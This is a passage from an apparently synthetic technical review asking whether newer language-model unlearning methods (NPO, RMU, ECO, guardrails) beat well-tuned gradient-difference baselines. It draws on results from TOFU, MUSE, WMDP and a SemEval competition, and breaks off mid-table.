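# Do newer unlearning methods for language models beat well-tuned simple baselines?

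## Language model unlearning and its simple baselines

Language model unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen material but keeps its other abilities. The material may be private, such as a person's medical record; copyrighted, such as the text of a novel; or dangerous, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Much of the early motive came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, but a model that memorized the data in training can still output it. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Removing dangerous knowledge would prevent the model from revealing it even when those prompts work.

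The sure way to remove material from a language model is to retrain it from scratch without that material. Doing this for every request takes too much compute, so researchers look for ways to modify the trained model that approximate the same result with less. They have published dozens of methods since 2023, and most of the papers report gains over a few simple baselines. Judging those gains requires knowing how the baselines work, how researchers score them, and how much their results depend on settings.

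### Forgetting and retaining

An unlearning experiment starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains content the model should no longer store or reveal. The retain set contains examples the model should handle as before, and many methods train on it to protect the model's abilities. The standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the reference practical to train by limiting the problem to facts learned in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented facts about fictitious authors, and a second copy on all of those facts except the ones marked for forgetting. The second copy served as the reference. Researchers have no such shortcut for knowledge that a model picked up in its original training on web text, so they can only check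 that scores fall on the unwanted topic and hold steady on others.

The reference is useful because a model that never saw the forget set still scores above zero on it. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about news articles and scored how much each answer overlapped with the true one, from 0 to 100. The model trained on the articles scored 63.9. The retrained reference scored 33.1, presumably because a fluent guess shares words with the true answer. A method that lowers this score to 0 is therefore well below the reference's 33.1, a failure known as over-forgetting.

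Over-forgetting is easy to produce because the same weights store both the unwanted facts and the wanted ones. A change that makes one author's birthplace less likely also disturbs the sentence patterns the model uses to answer questions about every other author. Maini and colleagues observed this when they unlearned 5% of their invented authors with gradient difference, a method described below. As scores on the forget set fell, scores on the other invented authors also fell sharply, while scores on real authors fell less and scores on general world facts hardly changed. The model lost more of the knowledge closest to the forget set, a pattern the paper calls knowledge entanglement. In the news experiment, plain gradient ascent brought the forget-set score to 0, which counts as perfect forgetting, but it also brought the retain-set score to 0, where the reference scored 55.0.

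### The baseline methods

Training a language model means adjusting its weights in small steps to lower a loss. For a question x with answer y, the loss is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model currently gives to that answer, so the loss is small when the answer is likely. Let L(F) be the average loss over the forget set F, and L(R) the average loss over the retain set R. Let p₀ be the probabilities from the original model, before unlearning. Each method below specifies a quantity to minimize.

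Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

−L(F)

which is the same as making the loss on the unwanted answers as large as possible. The objective has no floor, so the push continues long after the answers have become unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, gave the usual outcome the name "catastrophic collapse": the model drifts quickly away from its starting point and ends up producing gibberish.

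Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

−L(F) + λL(R)

A larger retain weight λ protects the model's abilities more but slows forgetting. Maini and colleagues weighted the two terms equally (λ = 1) and drew one retain example at random for every forget example. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, used the same objective but left λ adjustable, and much of the dispute over this baseline is about which value to choose.

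The KL variant keeps the first term and replaces the second:

−L(F) + average over R of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the original model's predictions for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the current model's. GradDiff trains the model to predict the correct text of the retain set, whereas the KL term trains it to match the original model's predictions on that text, including any mistakes.

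Refusal training does without gradient ascent. It minimizes

L(F′) + λL(R)

where F′ contains the forget-set questions with new answers such as "I do not know the answer". Maini and colleagues wrote 100 versions of that reply and again used λ = 1. Both terms are normal training losses, so the objective does not run off to infinity. The cost is that refusals can spread: Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way decline commonsense questions. The method's name is a trap for readers, since Maini and colleagues call it "preference optimization" and later work calls it IdkNLL.

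Negative preference optimization, or NPO, came out of a technique for training models on human preferences, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and treated the forget-set answer as the rejected one. The resulting objective is

(2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

where β is a positive setting. The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

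W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀ and W is 1. As the answer becomes unlikely, W shrinks toward 0 and the push fades, which is why NPO is more stable than gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, a common choice, W is about 0.002 once the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of 10³⁰, which happens to a thirty-token answer when each token becomes ten times less likely. As β approaches 0, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers usually add GradDiff's retain term, λL(R), to NPO.

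RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as fixing a random direction u and a scale c, then training the model to move its activations on forget-set text toward the single point c·u. A second loss term keeps activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. The choice of layer and c are hyperparameters specific to RMU.

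A guardrail baseline does not change the model's weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) prefix each question with a short instruction to answer as if the model had never known the Harry Potter books and not to mention having unlearned anything. Other guardrails filter the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. The material stays in the model, so a guardrail can only protect against people who lack access to the weights.

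### Benchmarks and measures

Most comparisons use one or more of three benchmarks. TOFU contains profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers each, and methods are tested on removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts are made up, researchers know exactly where the model learned them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for the field.

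MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books, with fan-wiki pages about the series as the retain set for the books. It scores six properties. Three matter to the data's owner and cover whether the model copies the text verbatim, answers questions about its content, or reveals that it was in the training set. The other three matter to the company running the model and cover whether the model keeps its other abilities and whether the unlearning method can handle large forget sets and repeated requests.

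WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 questions and introduced the unlearning method RMU. The forget set consists of documents on the hazardous topics, not the test questions, and the retain set is usually general encyclopedia text. A broad exam called MMLU measures how much other knowledge the model keeps. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that has lost the hazardous knowledge should score about 25%. WMDP shows the same entanglement as TOFU. Another version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested CUT, a method close to RMU that steers activations from those of an "expert" toward those of a "novice". CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its overall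 MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on the MMLU topics nearest the target, virology and computer security, dropped heavily.

Several measures recur in the argument over baselines. Extraction strength asks how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If k is the smallest number of tokens that suffices and |y| is the length of the answer, then

extraction strength = 1 − k / |y|

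Suppose an answer has 20 tokens. A model scores 0.8 if it finishes the answer after being given the first 4, and 0.1 if it needs the first 18. Unlearning should lower the score on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set.

Model utility is TOFU's summary of what the model can still do. It uses three scores on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors, and world facts. The scores are the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with what the model writes, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong answers with that of a reworded right one. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine scores so that one very bad score lowers the result sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31. TOFU's other measure, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical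 test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retrained reference could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given text was in the training data, usually from how low the model's loss on it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes a patient's records from a diagnostic model. An attacker who can tell that the records were once there learns something about the patient's illness. MUSE runs such an attack on the unlearned model and on the retrained reference and reports the relative difference as a score called PrivLeak, for which 0 is ideal. A strongly negative score means that the forget set still looks like training data, and a strongly positive one means that its loss has become abnormally high, which also reveals that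 the model was trained on it. On the news articles, GradDiff scored 108 and the KL variant scored −96. The two runs had the same learning rate and stopping rule and differed only in the term that protects the retain set.

### What "well-tuned", "simple" and "newer" mean

A spread that wide suggests that a baseline's score depends on its configuration as much as on the method. Four choices matter most: the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step; the retain weight λ, which balances forgetting against protecting other knowledge; the stopping point; and method-specific settings, such as β for NPO or the layer and scale for RMU.

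A higher retain weight can improve forgetting as well as utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 5 for NPO on the 10% TOFU task, model utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then fell. They guess that the retain term preserves the sentence patterns of normal answers, so the model gives fluent wrong answers much as the retrained reference does. The best weight also depends on the task. They used 5 for forgetting half of TOFU and 12 for forgetting 90% of it.

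Choosing when to stop is harder in unlearning than in ordinary training. On the 1% task, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell quickly, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop in a new case. The loss doesn't reliably show when to stop either. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, found that the training objective kept moving steadily in one direction while test results first improved and then got worse. They also found that good settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. Lee and colleagues stopped each gradient-based run once its retain-set score fell below the retrained reference's, or after ten passes over the data. That rule is sensible for an experiment, but a developer handling a real deletion request has no retrained reference.

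A well-tuned baseline is one whose settings were chosen by a search on the model and data at hand, with a tuning budget (the number of settings tried before reporting the best result) comparable to that of the method it is compared with. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and comparison of methods, gave each method 27 trials. For NPO, these covered three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of β. The same number of trials can require different amounts of computing. When Yang and colleagues timed runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, GradDiff took about 10 minutes and NPO about 20, so a fixed amount of computing would allow twice as many GradDiff trials. The original TOFU paper did not tune GradDiff by any of these standards, because it used one learning rate and fixed λ at 1.

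"Simple" and "newer" are looser terms, and what they cover changes over time. In April 2024, NPO was the new method and gradient ascent was the baseline to beat. Later that year, Wang and colleagues listed NPO among the baselines, and *GUARD* (2025), which proposes a method that works while the model generates text, compares it with NPO, GradDiff, prompts and output filters. Similarly, RMU's inventors presented it as the state of the art in 2024, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews it as a baseline, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Newer methods also aren't always more complicated. SimNPO, a successor to NPO, is simpler than NPO because it removes the original model from the formula. A claim that newer methods beat simple ones can therefore be checked only if it gives a date and names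 the methods.

Researchers who have looked at such claims hold four main views.

- Gradient-based baselines such as GradDiff, once carefully tuned, match or beat many of the methods published to replace them.
- Prompts, filters and knowledge editing (rewriting particular facts in the weights) are enough for many of the purposes that unlearning is meant to serve.
- Newer methods are real improvements, because they remove the material with less damage to the model or with more stable training.
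- Existing tests cannot show progress by any method, because a good score on them does not establish that the material is gone.

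## The view that tuned gradient methods match newer ones

If a baseline's score depends this heavily on its settings, some reported gains over it may only reflect bad settings. Wang and colleagues presented the best evidence for this suspicion at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They compared gradient ascent, GradDiff, the KL variant, refusal training, NPO and RMU. After tuning the four that have settings of their own, they concluded that early gradient methods can outperform more advanced ones.

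In *Unlearning with Control*, an early version of the same study, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) got worse results from gradient methods. They ran gradient ascent, GradDiff and the KL variant with TOFU's default settings. On Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, all three erased the 10% forget set but also reduced the retained score to zero. After a correction for this damage, GradDiff did best, but it only lowered extraction strength from 0.78 to 0.48. In the published version, with a tuned retain weight, GradDiff left an extraction strength of 0.10. The two versions also use different batch sizes and slightly different scores, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

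### Calibration by mixing weights

The correction addresses the difficulty of comparing raw scores when methods differ in both forgetting and retention. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, the original model had an extraction strength of about 0.83 on both the forget set and the retain set. NPO lowered the forget-set score to 0.16 and the retain-set score to 0.69. The KL variant lowered them to 0.03 and 0.27. Ranking these two results requires deciding how much retained knowledge a given amount of forgetting is worth.

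Wang and colleagues avoid that decision. In five steps, they bring every model back to about the same retained score and then compare how much of the forget set is left.

1. Unlearn in the usual way, and keep both the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ.
2. Choose a share α between 0 and 1 and mix the two sets of weights: (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ. At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully unlearned one.
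3. Measure the mixed model's extraction strength on 400 retained questions that played no part in the unlearning. The mixture passes if it keeps at least a fraction τ of the original score. They set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft.
4. Search for the largest α that passes. Start at 0.5, go halfway toward 1 after a pass or halfway toward 0 after a failure, and repeat. This works because the retained score falls fairly steadily as α rises.
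5. Measure the resulting mixture on the forget set, where a lower score is better.

On Llama-2-7B the original retained score was 0.828, so a mixture had to keep about 0.745.

They chose extraction strength after testing five candidate measures against attacks on unlearned models. A jailbreak prompt, or a small decoder trained on the model's inner layers, can change a model's output without changing what its weights store. A good measure should therefore give closely related scores before and after such an attack. Extraction strength met this standard best overall. They advise against using word overlap with the true answer because its scores shifted too much.

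### What the tuned methods left behind

Wang and colleagues published the calibrated score for every setting they tried. The table below gives each method's extraction strength on the forget set at one of those settings: λ = 2 for GradDiff, λ = 10 for the KL variant, β = 0.5 and λ = 20 for NPO, and a middle layer with c = 4 for RMU.

| Model and share forgotten | Before | GradDiff | KL variant | NPO | RMU |
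| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.804 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.254 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.774 | 0.339 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.403 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.831 | 0.098 | 0.279 | 0.370 | 0.753 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.597 | 0.345 | 0.212 | 0.126 | 0.597 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.562 | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.531 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.530 | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.350 | 0.503 |

The strongest evidence for GradDiff comes from the 10% task on Llama-2-7B, where it left about a quarter as much of the target material as NPO and an eighth as much as RMU. But its lead over NPO nearly disappeared when the questions were reworded, with GradDiff leaving 0.120 and NPO 0.124. GradDiff's advantage may therefore come mostly from breaking the link between an answer and the exact question the model was trained on. On Phi-1.5, NPO beat GradDiff on all three tasks, by a large margin on the 1% task.

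The view looks stronger when each method can use a different setting for each task. Among runs that kept the required retained score, the best comes from GradDiff or the KL variant on five of the six tasks. On Phi-1.5, the KL variant gets down to 0.21 at 5% and 0.24 at 10%, compared with 0.31 and 0.43 for NPO. NPO keeps its lead only on Phi-1.5 at 1%. On Llama-2-7B at 5%, GradDiff and NPO are nearly level at 0.090 and 0.102. The older methods led despite having fewer attempts, since Wang and colleagues tried 8 settings each for GradDiff and the KL variant, 18 for NPO and 21 for RMU.

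They also suggest why NPO does worse on the larger model. NPO uses a weight that scales down its updates as unlearning proceeds. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, this weight fell to almost zero shortly after the first pass through the data, and extraction strength hardly changed afterwards. The weight can therefore effectively stop unlearning before the material is gone. Gradient ascent instead goes too far, since its loss kept growing after extraction strength had quickly reached zero. GradDiff also tends to go too far, but its retain term limits the damage, and calibration removes some of the damage that remains.

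RMU's last place is less reliable because Wang and colleagues tried values of its scale c only up to 10. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which tunes the same baselines for a later comparison, searches up to 100. The models differ, so the right scale may differ too, but RMU's results barely moved at any setting Wang and colleagues tried, so their range may have been wrong.

### Cheap adjustments

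Wang and colleagues then tried several changes to the KL variant's training procedure that add little computation. Without them, the variant scored 0.279 on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B.

Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, had a large effect. The KL variant left 0.70 of the forget set with batches of 4, 0.23 with batches of 12, and 0.40 with batches of 20. Stopping early also helped. One pass through the data instead of five lowered the score to 0.22, and on the 5% task, three passes lowered it from 0.095 to 0.005.

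The most striking result came from temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Wang and colleagues applied it only to the forget term, where a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and so discourages excessive unlearning. A constant of 2 lowered the score on the 10% task to 0.07, and to zero on paraphrased text. However, that model scored only 0.685 on the retain set, well under the required 0.745, so part of the improvement came from extra damage to retained knowledge. On the 5% task, the same constant made the score slightly worse.

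On Llama-2-7B, every learning rate other than the default of 10⁻⁵ gave worse results. At ten times the default, the calibrated model reproduced more of the 10% forget set than the original model did. Loss selection, which skips tokens the model has already forgotten well enough, also did worse than the unmodified method on all three tasks, though it helped on Phi-1.5 with the 5% forget set.

Changing the batch size from 4 to 12 moved the score by 0.47, while GradDiff and NPO were only 0.27 apart. This supports the claim that ordinary settings can matter more than the choice of method. But Wang and colleagues did not publish a similar search over batch sizes for GradDiff or NPO, and such a search might change which of the two scores higher.

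### Weak points in the comparison

GradDiff's best result depends on a single value of λ. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.29 at λ = 1, 0.098 at λ = 2 and 0.32 at λ = 4, where lower is better. The low score at λ = 2 could be a real optimum or luck. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, but they include two sets of NPO results with the same nominal settings (β = 0.5, λ = 1), which scored 0.50 and 0.61 on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. If 0.1 is a typical difference between repeats, GradDiff's lead over NPO on the 10% task is probably real at λ = 2, but its scores at λ = 1 and λ = 4 are indistinguishable from NPO's 0.32 and 0.37.

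Calibration also only roughly matches the retained scores. GradDiff's run at λ = 4 scored 0.730 and the NPO run in the table's 5% row scored 0.721, both below the threshold of 0.745. This may be because the published search procedure returns the last mixture it tried, whether or not that mixture met the threshold. The error goes the other way in one set of results for Phi-1.5, where the calibrated models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on the retain set, above the original model's 0.44.

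The best method can also depend on how much retained knowledge a model is allowed to lose. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with looser thresholds and reported that the ranking of methods stayed the same, but GradDiff and NPO switched places on Llama-2-7B. When the model could lose 40% of its retained score, GradDiff left almost none of the targeted knowledge (0.003), while NPO left 0.28. With a 10% limit, GradDiff left 0.33 and NPO 0.12. Even plain gradient ascent beat NPO under the looser limit, although it came last of the six methods under the tighter one. A developer who needs to keep nearly all of the model's other knowledge would therefore have chosen NPO over GradDiff on this task, at least at the settings used here.

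Mixing the weights may favour methods that overshoot. Calibration can pull a model that went too far back toward the original, but it cannot push a model that stopped short any further, since α cannot exceed 1. It can also undo most of NPO's forgetting for a small gain in retained knowledge. NPO's raw run on the 10% task, which appears to have used λ = 1, scored 0.69 on the retain set and 0.16 on the forget set. After calibration, NPO runs with λ = 1 scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the retain set but 0.54 to 0.65 on the forget set. A higher retain weight also protected retained knowledge, with less loss of forgetting.

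Overshooting alone isn't enough to do well after calibration, though. Before calibration, gradient ascent and RMU had overshot as far as possible, scoring zero on both the forget and retain sets. Afterward, RMU still left 0.75 on the 10% task, and gradient ascent, in the early version of the study, ended up where it had started. Calibration favors methods whose weight changes, when scaled down, still reduce performance more on the forget set than on the retain set. That is a reasonable criterion, and mixing weights can be part of a practical method. Yang and colleagues blend the weights of unlearned models as a substitute for repeated tuning.

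A more serious problem is that extraction strength cannot detect excessive unlearning, because the score is already zero once a model cannot complete an answer, however much longer training continues. In the early version of the study, Wang and colleagues asked a model about a fictitious author's latest book at two points in a GradDiff run. After 20 steps it gave a plausible wrong title, and after 250 steps it repeated the word "Kuwait". Both answers hide the true title, but the second makes it clear that someone tampered with the model. The published comparison has no membership-inference test, which would penalize this overshoot. Dorna and colleagues ranked GradDiff first only when they left privacy out of the score. The calibrated results also date from 2024 and all come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and two models released in 2023. Tests on other benchmarks are needed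 to establish whether the pattern holds.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best independent support comes from a competition that did test privacy. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), 24 teams submitted unlearning code. The organizers ran the code on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen, and discarded runs that took too long. These sets contained invented short stories, invented personal records and real Wikipedia biographies. The final score averaged three measures: how well the model forgot and retained this material, how it did on MMLU, and how close a membership-inference attack came to random guessing. The last measure penalized forgetting too much as well as too little.

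The winning team, AILS-NTUA, used GradDiff. The team trained small added matrices instead of all the weights (LoRA) and mixed pieces of the forget set with a larger sample of retained text. It scored 0.706 on a 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.487 for the runner-up, and also won on a 1-billion-parameter model. The organizers had run GradDiff and three other standard methods with fixed settings as a reference, and found that those settings made the larger model forget too much and the smaller one too little. How well GradDiff worked therefore depended on how carefully it was set up.

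The margin came entirely from the privacy test, where AILS-NTUA scored 0.847 and the runner-up, ZJUKLAB, scored 0.048. ZJUKLAB did better on both other parts. It had merged two models, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, both trained with a combination of NPO, the KL term and GradDiff. This result answers part of the complaint about Wang and colleagues' study by showing that GradDiff can pass a membership-inference test. However, the attack covered only the Wikipedia biographies, and *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) warns that membership inference and word overlap are not enough to establish successful unlearning.

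Unlearning also lowered the winning model's MMLU accuracy from 0.494 to 0.443, and the organizers learned of prompts that made the model produce garbage. Another team using a version of GradDiff scored 0.711, slightly above the winner, but its model's MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275, and the organizers disqualified it on the larger model. Contest results also depend on each team's skill at sampling data and saving compute, as well as on the objective. They can show that GradDiff is good enough to win, but not that NPO or RMU would have lost if the same team had used them.

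*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) applies twelve methods to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and tests them on open-ended questions as well as multiple choice. NPO and related methods removed nearly all of the target answers, while RMU left an intermediate amount. But NPO did substantially worse than methods like RMU at answering other open-ended questions, a loss that wasn't visible in multiple-choice tests. RMU's poor results on TOFU therefore don't apply to every use, and a developer who mainly wants to keep a model useful might still prefer it.

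The most direct challenges to this view come from two 2026 papers that also tuned the older methods. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned their baselines, including GradDiff, by Bayesian optimization, an automated search that uses earlier trials to pick the next one. Their new method still balanced forgetting and retention better on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real people. *Forget What Comes Next* compares methods across a range of settings, whereas calibration compares them at one level of retained performance. It traces each method's whole curve of forgetting against utility and ranks the methods by the area under it. Its new method, PINT, came out best on average over eight benchmarks. Neither comparison is independent, since each paper tests its own method, but the gap is now harder to attribute to poor tuning.

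These results count against the claim that a tuned GradDiff matches newer methods, but less against the idea behind it. The method of Yüce and colleagues keeps GradDiff's two-term structure. It limits the forget term and learns how much weight to give each word when forgetting, so that names and dates get most of the weight and ordinary grammar gets little. In their tests, the learned weights also improved NPO, SimNPO and refusal-style training.

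## The view that prompts, filters and knowledge editing are enough

Researchers who defend GradDiff still train the model's weights for each unlearning request, but others ask whether that is necessary. Most people use a language model through a chat window or a programming interface (API), so they see its answers and never its weights. For them, a prompt or filter that keeps the material out of the answers may be as good as removing it from the model.

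Thaker and colleagues made this case in 2024 by testing guardrails on three benchmarks that other researchers had built for fine-tuning methods. They assumed an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the deleted material but doesn't design prompts to break the guardrails.

### The first guardrail results

The first benchmark, *Who's Harry Potter?*, has 300 questions about the books, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the series. Instructing Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books cut its familiarity score by half. Eldan and Russinovich, who created the benchmark, got a larger reduction from 20 steps of fine-tuning on the same model. Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama-2-13B with the prompt beat the fine-tuned 7B model at 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the prompt beat every Llama model, mainly by refusing to answer.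 But these results compare a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, so we can't tell from them which approach would win on the same large model.

The instruction also made the model worse at unrelated questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7%. On two other tests, the prompted model did about as well as the original.

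On TOFU, the prompt had no effect. Thaker and colleagues therefore added an output filter to withhold any answer containing information about an author on the forget list. They tried four versions: GPT-4, an ordinary Llama-2-7B, the same Llama with a small trained classifier on top, and a plain search for the authors' names. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of forget-set questions the system declined, and the second is the share of retained questions it answered correctly.

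| Filter | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Name search | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

The name search does so well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Its success therefore reflects TOFU's design more than the strength of filters, and Thaker and colleagues later made similar criticisms of unlearning benchmarks in general. None of these filters would pass TOFU's forget-quality test, because a model retrained without the forget data would usually produce a guess where the filter refuses. Thaker and colleagues reply that a user with API access has no retrained model to compare against.

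The results on WMDP were weaker. Its answers are single letters, which an output filter can't usefully check, so the filter was applied to the questions instead. Llama-2-7B first judged whether a question involved biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question was on topic but unsuitable for the exam, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. This lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for RMU and 25% for guessing. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only slightly, from 58.1% to 56.6%. On chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU left it unchanged. A one-line prompt did about as well as the filter on biology but lowered MMLU to 46.1%.

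### Changing what the model reads

Two other methods alter the model's input in more elaborate ways. The earlier one is from *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023). Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative and must make it forget one review. The method starts every prompt with that review and a wrong label, adds two to six other reviews with correct labels, and ends with the user's question. The wrong label reduces the model's confidence on the forgotten review to about what it would be if the model had never trained on it. The correctly labeled reviews keep the model from overcorrecting. The method worked less well when the researchers kept the true label or replaced the forgotten review with a random one.

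The evaluation of in-context unlearning used a membership-inference attack that compares the model's loss on a forgotten example with the losses of models that never saw it. The attack's false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so the ideal detection rate was also 1%, the same as random guessing. In-context unlearning came closer to that ideal than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons, but gradient ascent is a weak baseline because it has no retain term. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, forgetting ten examples lowered the attack's detection rate from 2.5% to 1.4% but lowered the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%.

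*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this mostly tests classification rather than knowledge, and that teaching a model to give wrong outputs isn't forgetting. The prompt also gets longer with every deletion. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested up to 20 deletions and call larger requests infeasible with the current design. They also warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt. The method seems close to self-defeating for a privacy request, because the operator has to keep the deleted record and give it to the model with every question.

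ECO, short for embedding-corrupted prompts, avoids this by garbling the question. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small classifier to estimate how likely a question is to concern the forget set. Questions that score below a threshold go to the model unchanged. For the rest, ECO alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Changing the first number in each list is enough to make the model answer as if it had read something else.

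A stock refusal would be simpler, but Liu and colleagues want the output to resemble that of a retrained reference, which would seldom refuse. They therefore tune the strength of the corruption, σ. Let d(σ) be the average gap between the corrupted model's scores and the scores they expect from a retrained reference (25% on a four-option test, for example). They measure the gap at slightly higher and slightly lower strengths and move σ in the direction that shrinks it:

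σ_new = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

where μ is the size of the trial change and η sets how far to move. This requires only the model's outputs, and there is just one number to learn. For WMDP, they learned σ on one 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B, using 100 synthetic questions, and reused it on 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters.

On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 64.2% to 24.7% with no loss on MMLU. RMU lowered it to 29.7% and lost 1.4 points on MMLU, while a plain prompt lowered it only to 63.2%. ECO was also more precise. When the target was law, RMU cut accuracy on the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it unchanged. On TOFU, ECO's outputs were almost indistinguishable from the retrained reference model's by the benchmark's test, again with no loss of utility. But ECO's classifier for TOFU was trained on the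 whole forget set, which also supplies the test questions. The ECO paper reports that its classifiers can catch jailbreak prompts too, but the main TOFU result doesn't show what happens when a user asks about the same fact in a different way.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*. They had GPT-4o write indirect versions of TOFU's questions, such as one about the career of the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", without naming the author. On such questions, ECO reduced leaks by only 11.2% relative to the original model, and RMU, which changes the weights, reduced them by only 6.7%. GradDiff and NPO reduced leaks more but severely damaged utility.

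Their own method, CURE, is also a guardrail, but it works on the output. The model drafts an answer, a search finds the entries on the forget list that most resemble the question and draft, and an added module rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. CURE reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%. An output filter has an advantage on these questions because a leaked secret has to appear in the answer, however the user words the question.

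The table below combines Kim and colleagues' results on WMDP with those in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026). ICCU is a guardrail that writes refusal rules from the forget set. The two studies use different models and scoring, so only rows from the same study are comparable. A dash means the study doesn't give the figure.

| Study and model | Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMLU questions refused |
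| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | None | 62.5% | 54.6% | – |
| | Prompt | 52.6% | 44.3% | – |
| | ECO | 0.9% | 52.9% | – |
| | RMU | 1.9% | 50.4% | – |
| | NPO | 0.9% | 23.0% | – |
| Pan and Wang, Qwen3-14B | None | 79.6% | 74.7% | – |
| | Prompted filter | – | – | 28.4% |
| | ICCU | 27.1% | 73.1% | 3.3% |
| | RMU | 46.1% | 59.9% | – |
| | NPO | 26.3% | 25.1% | – |

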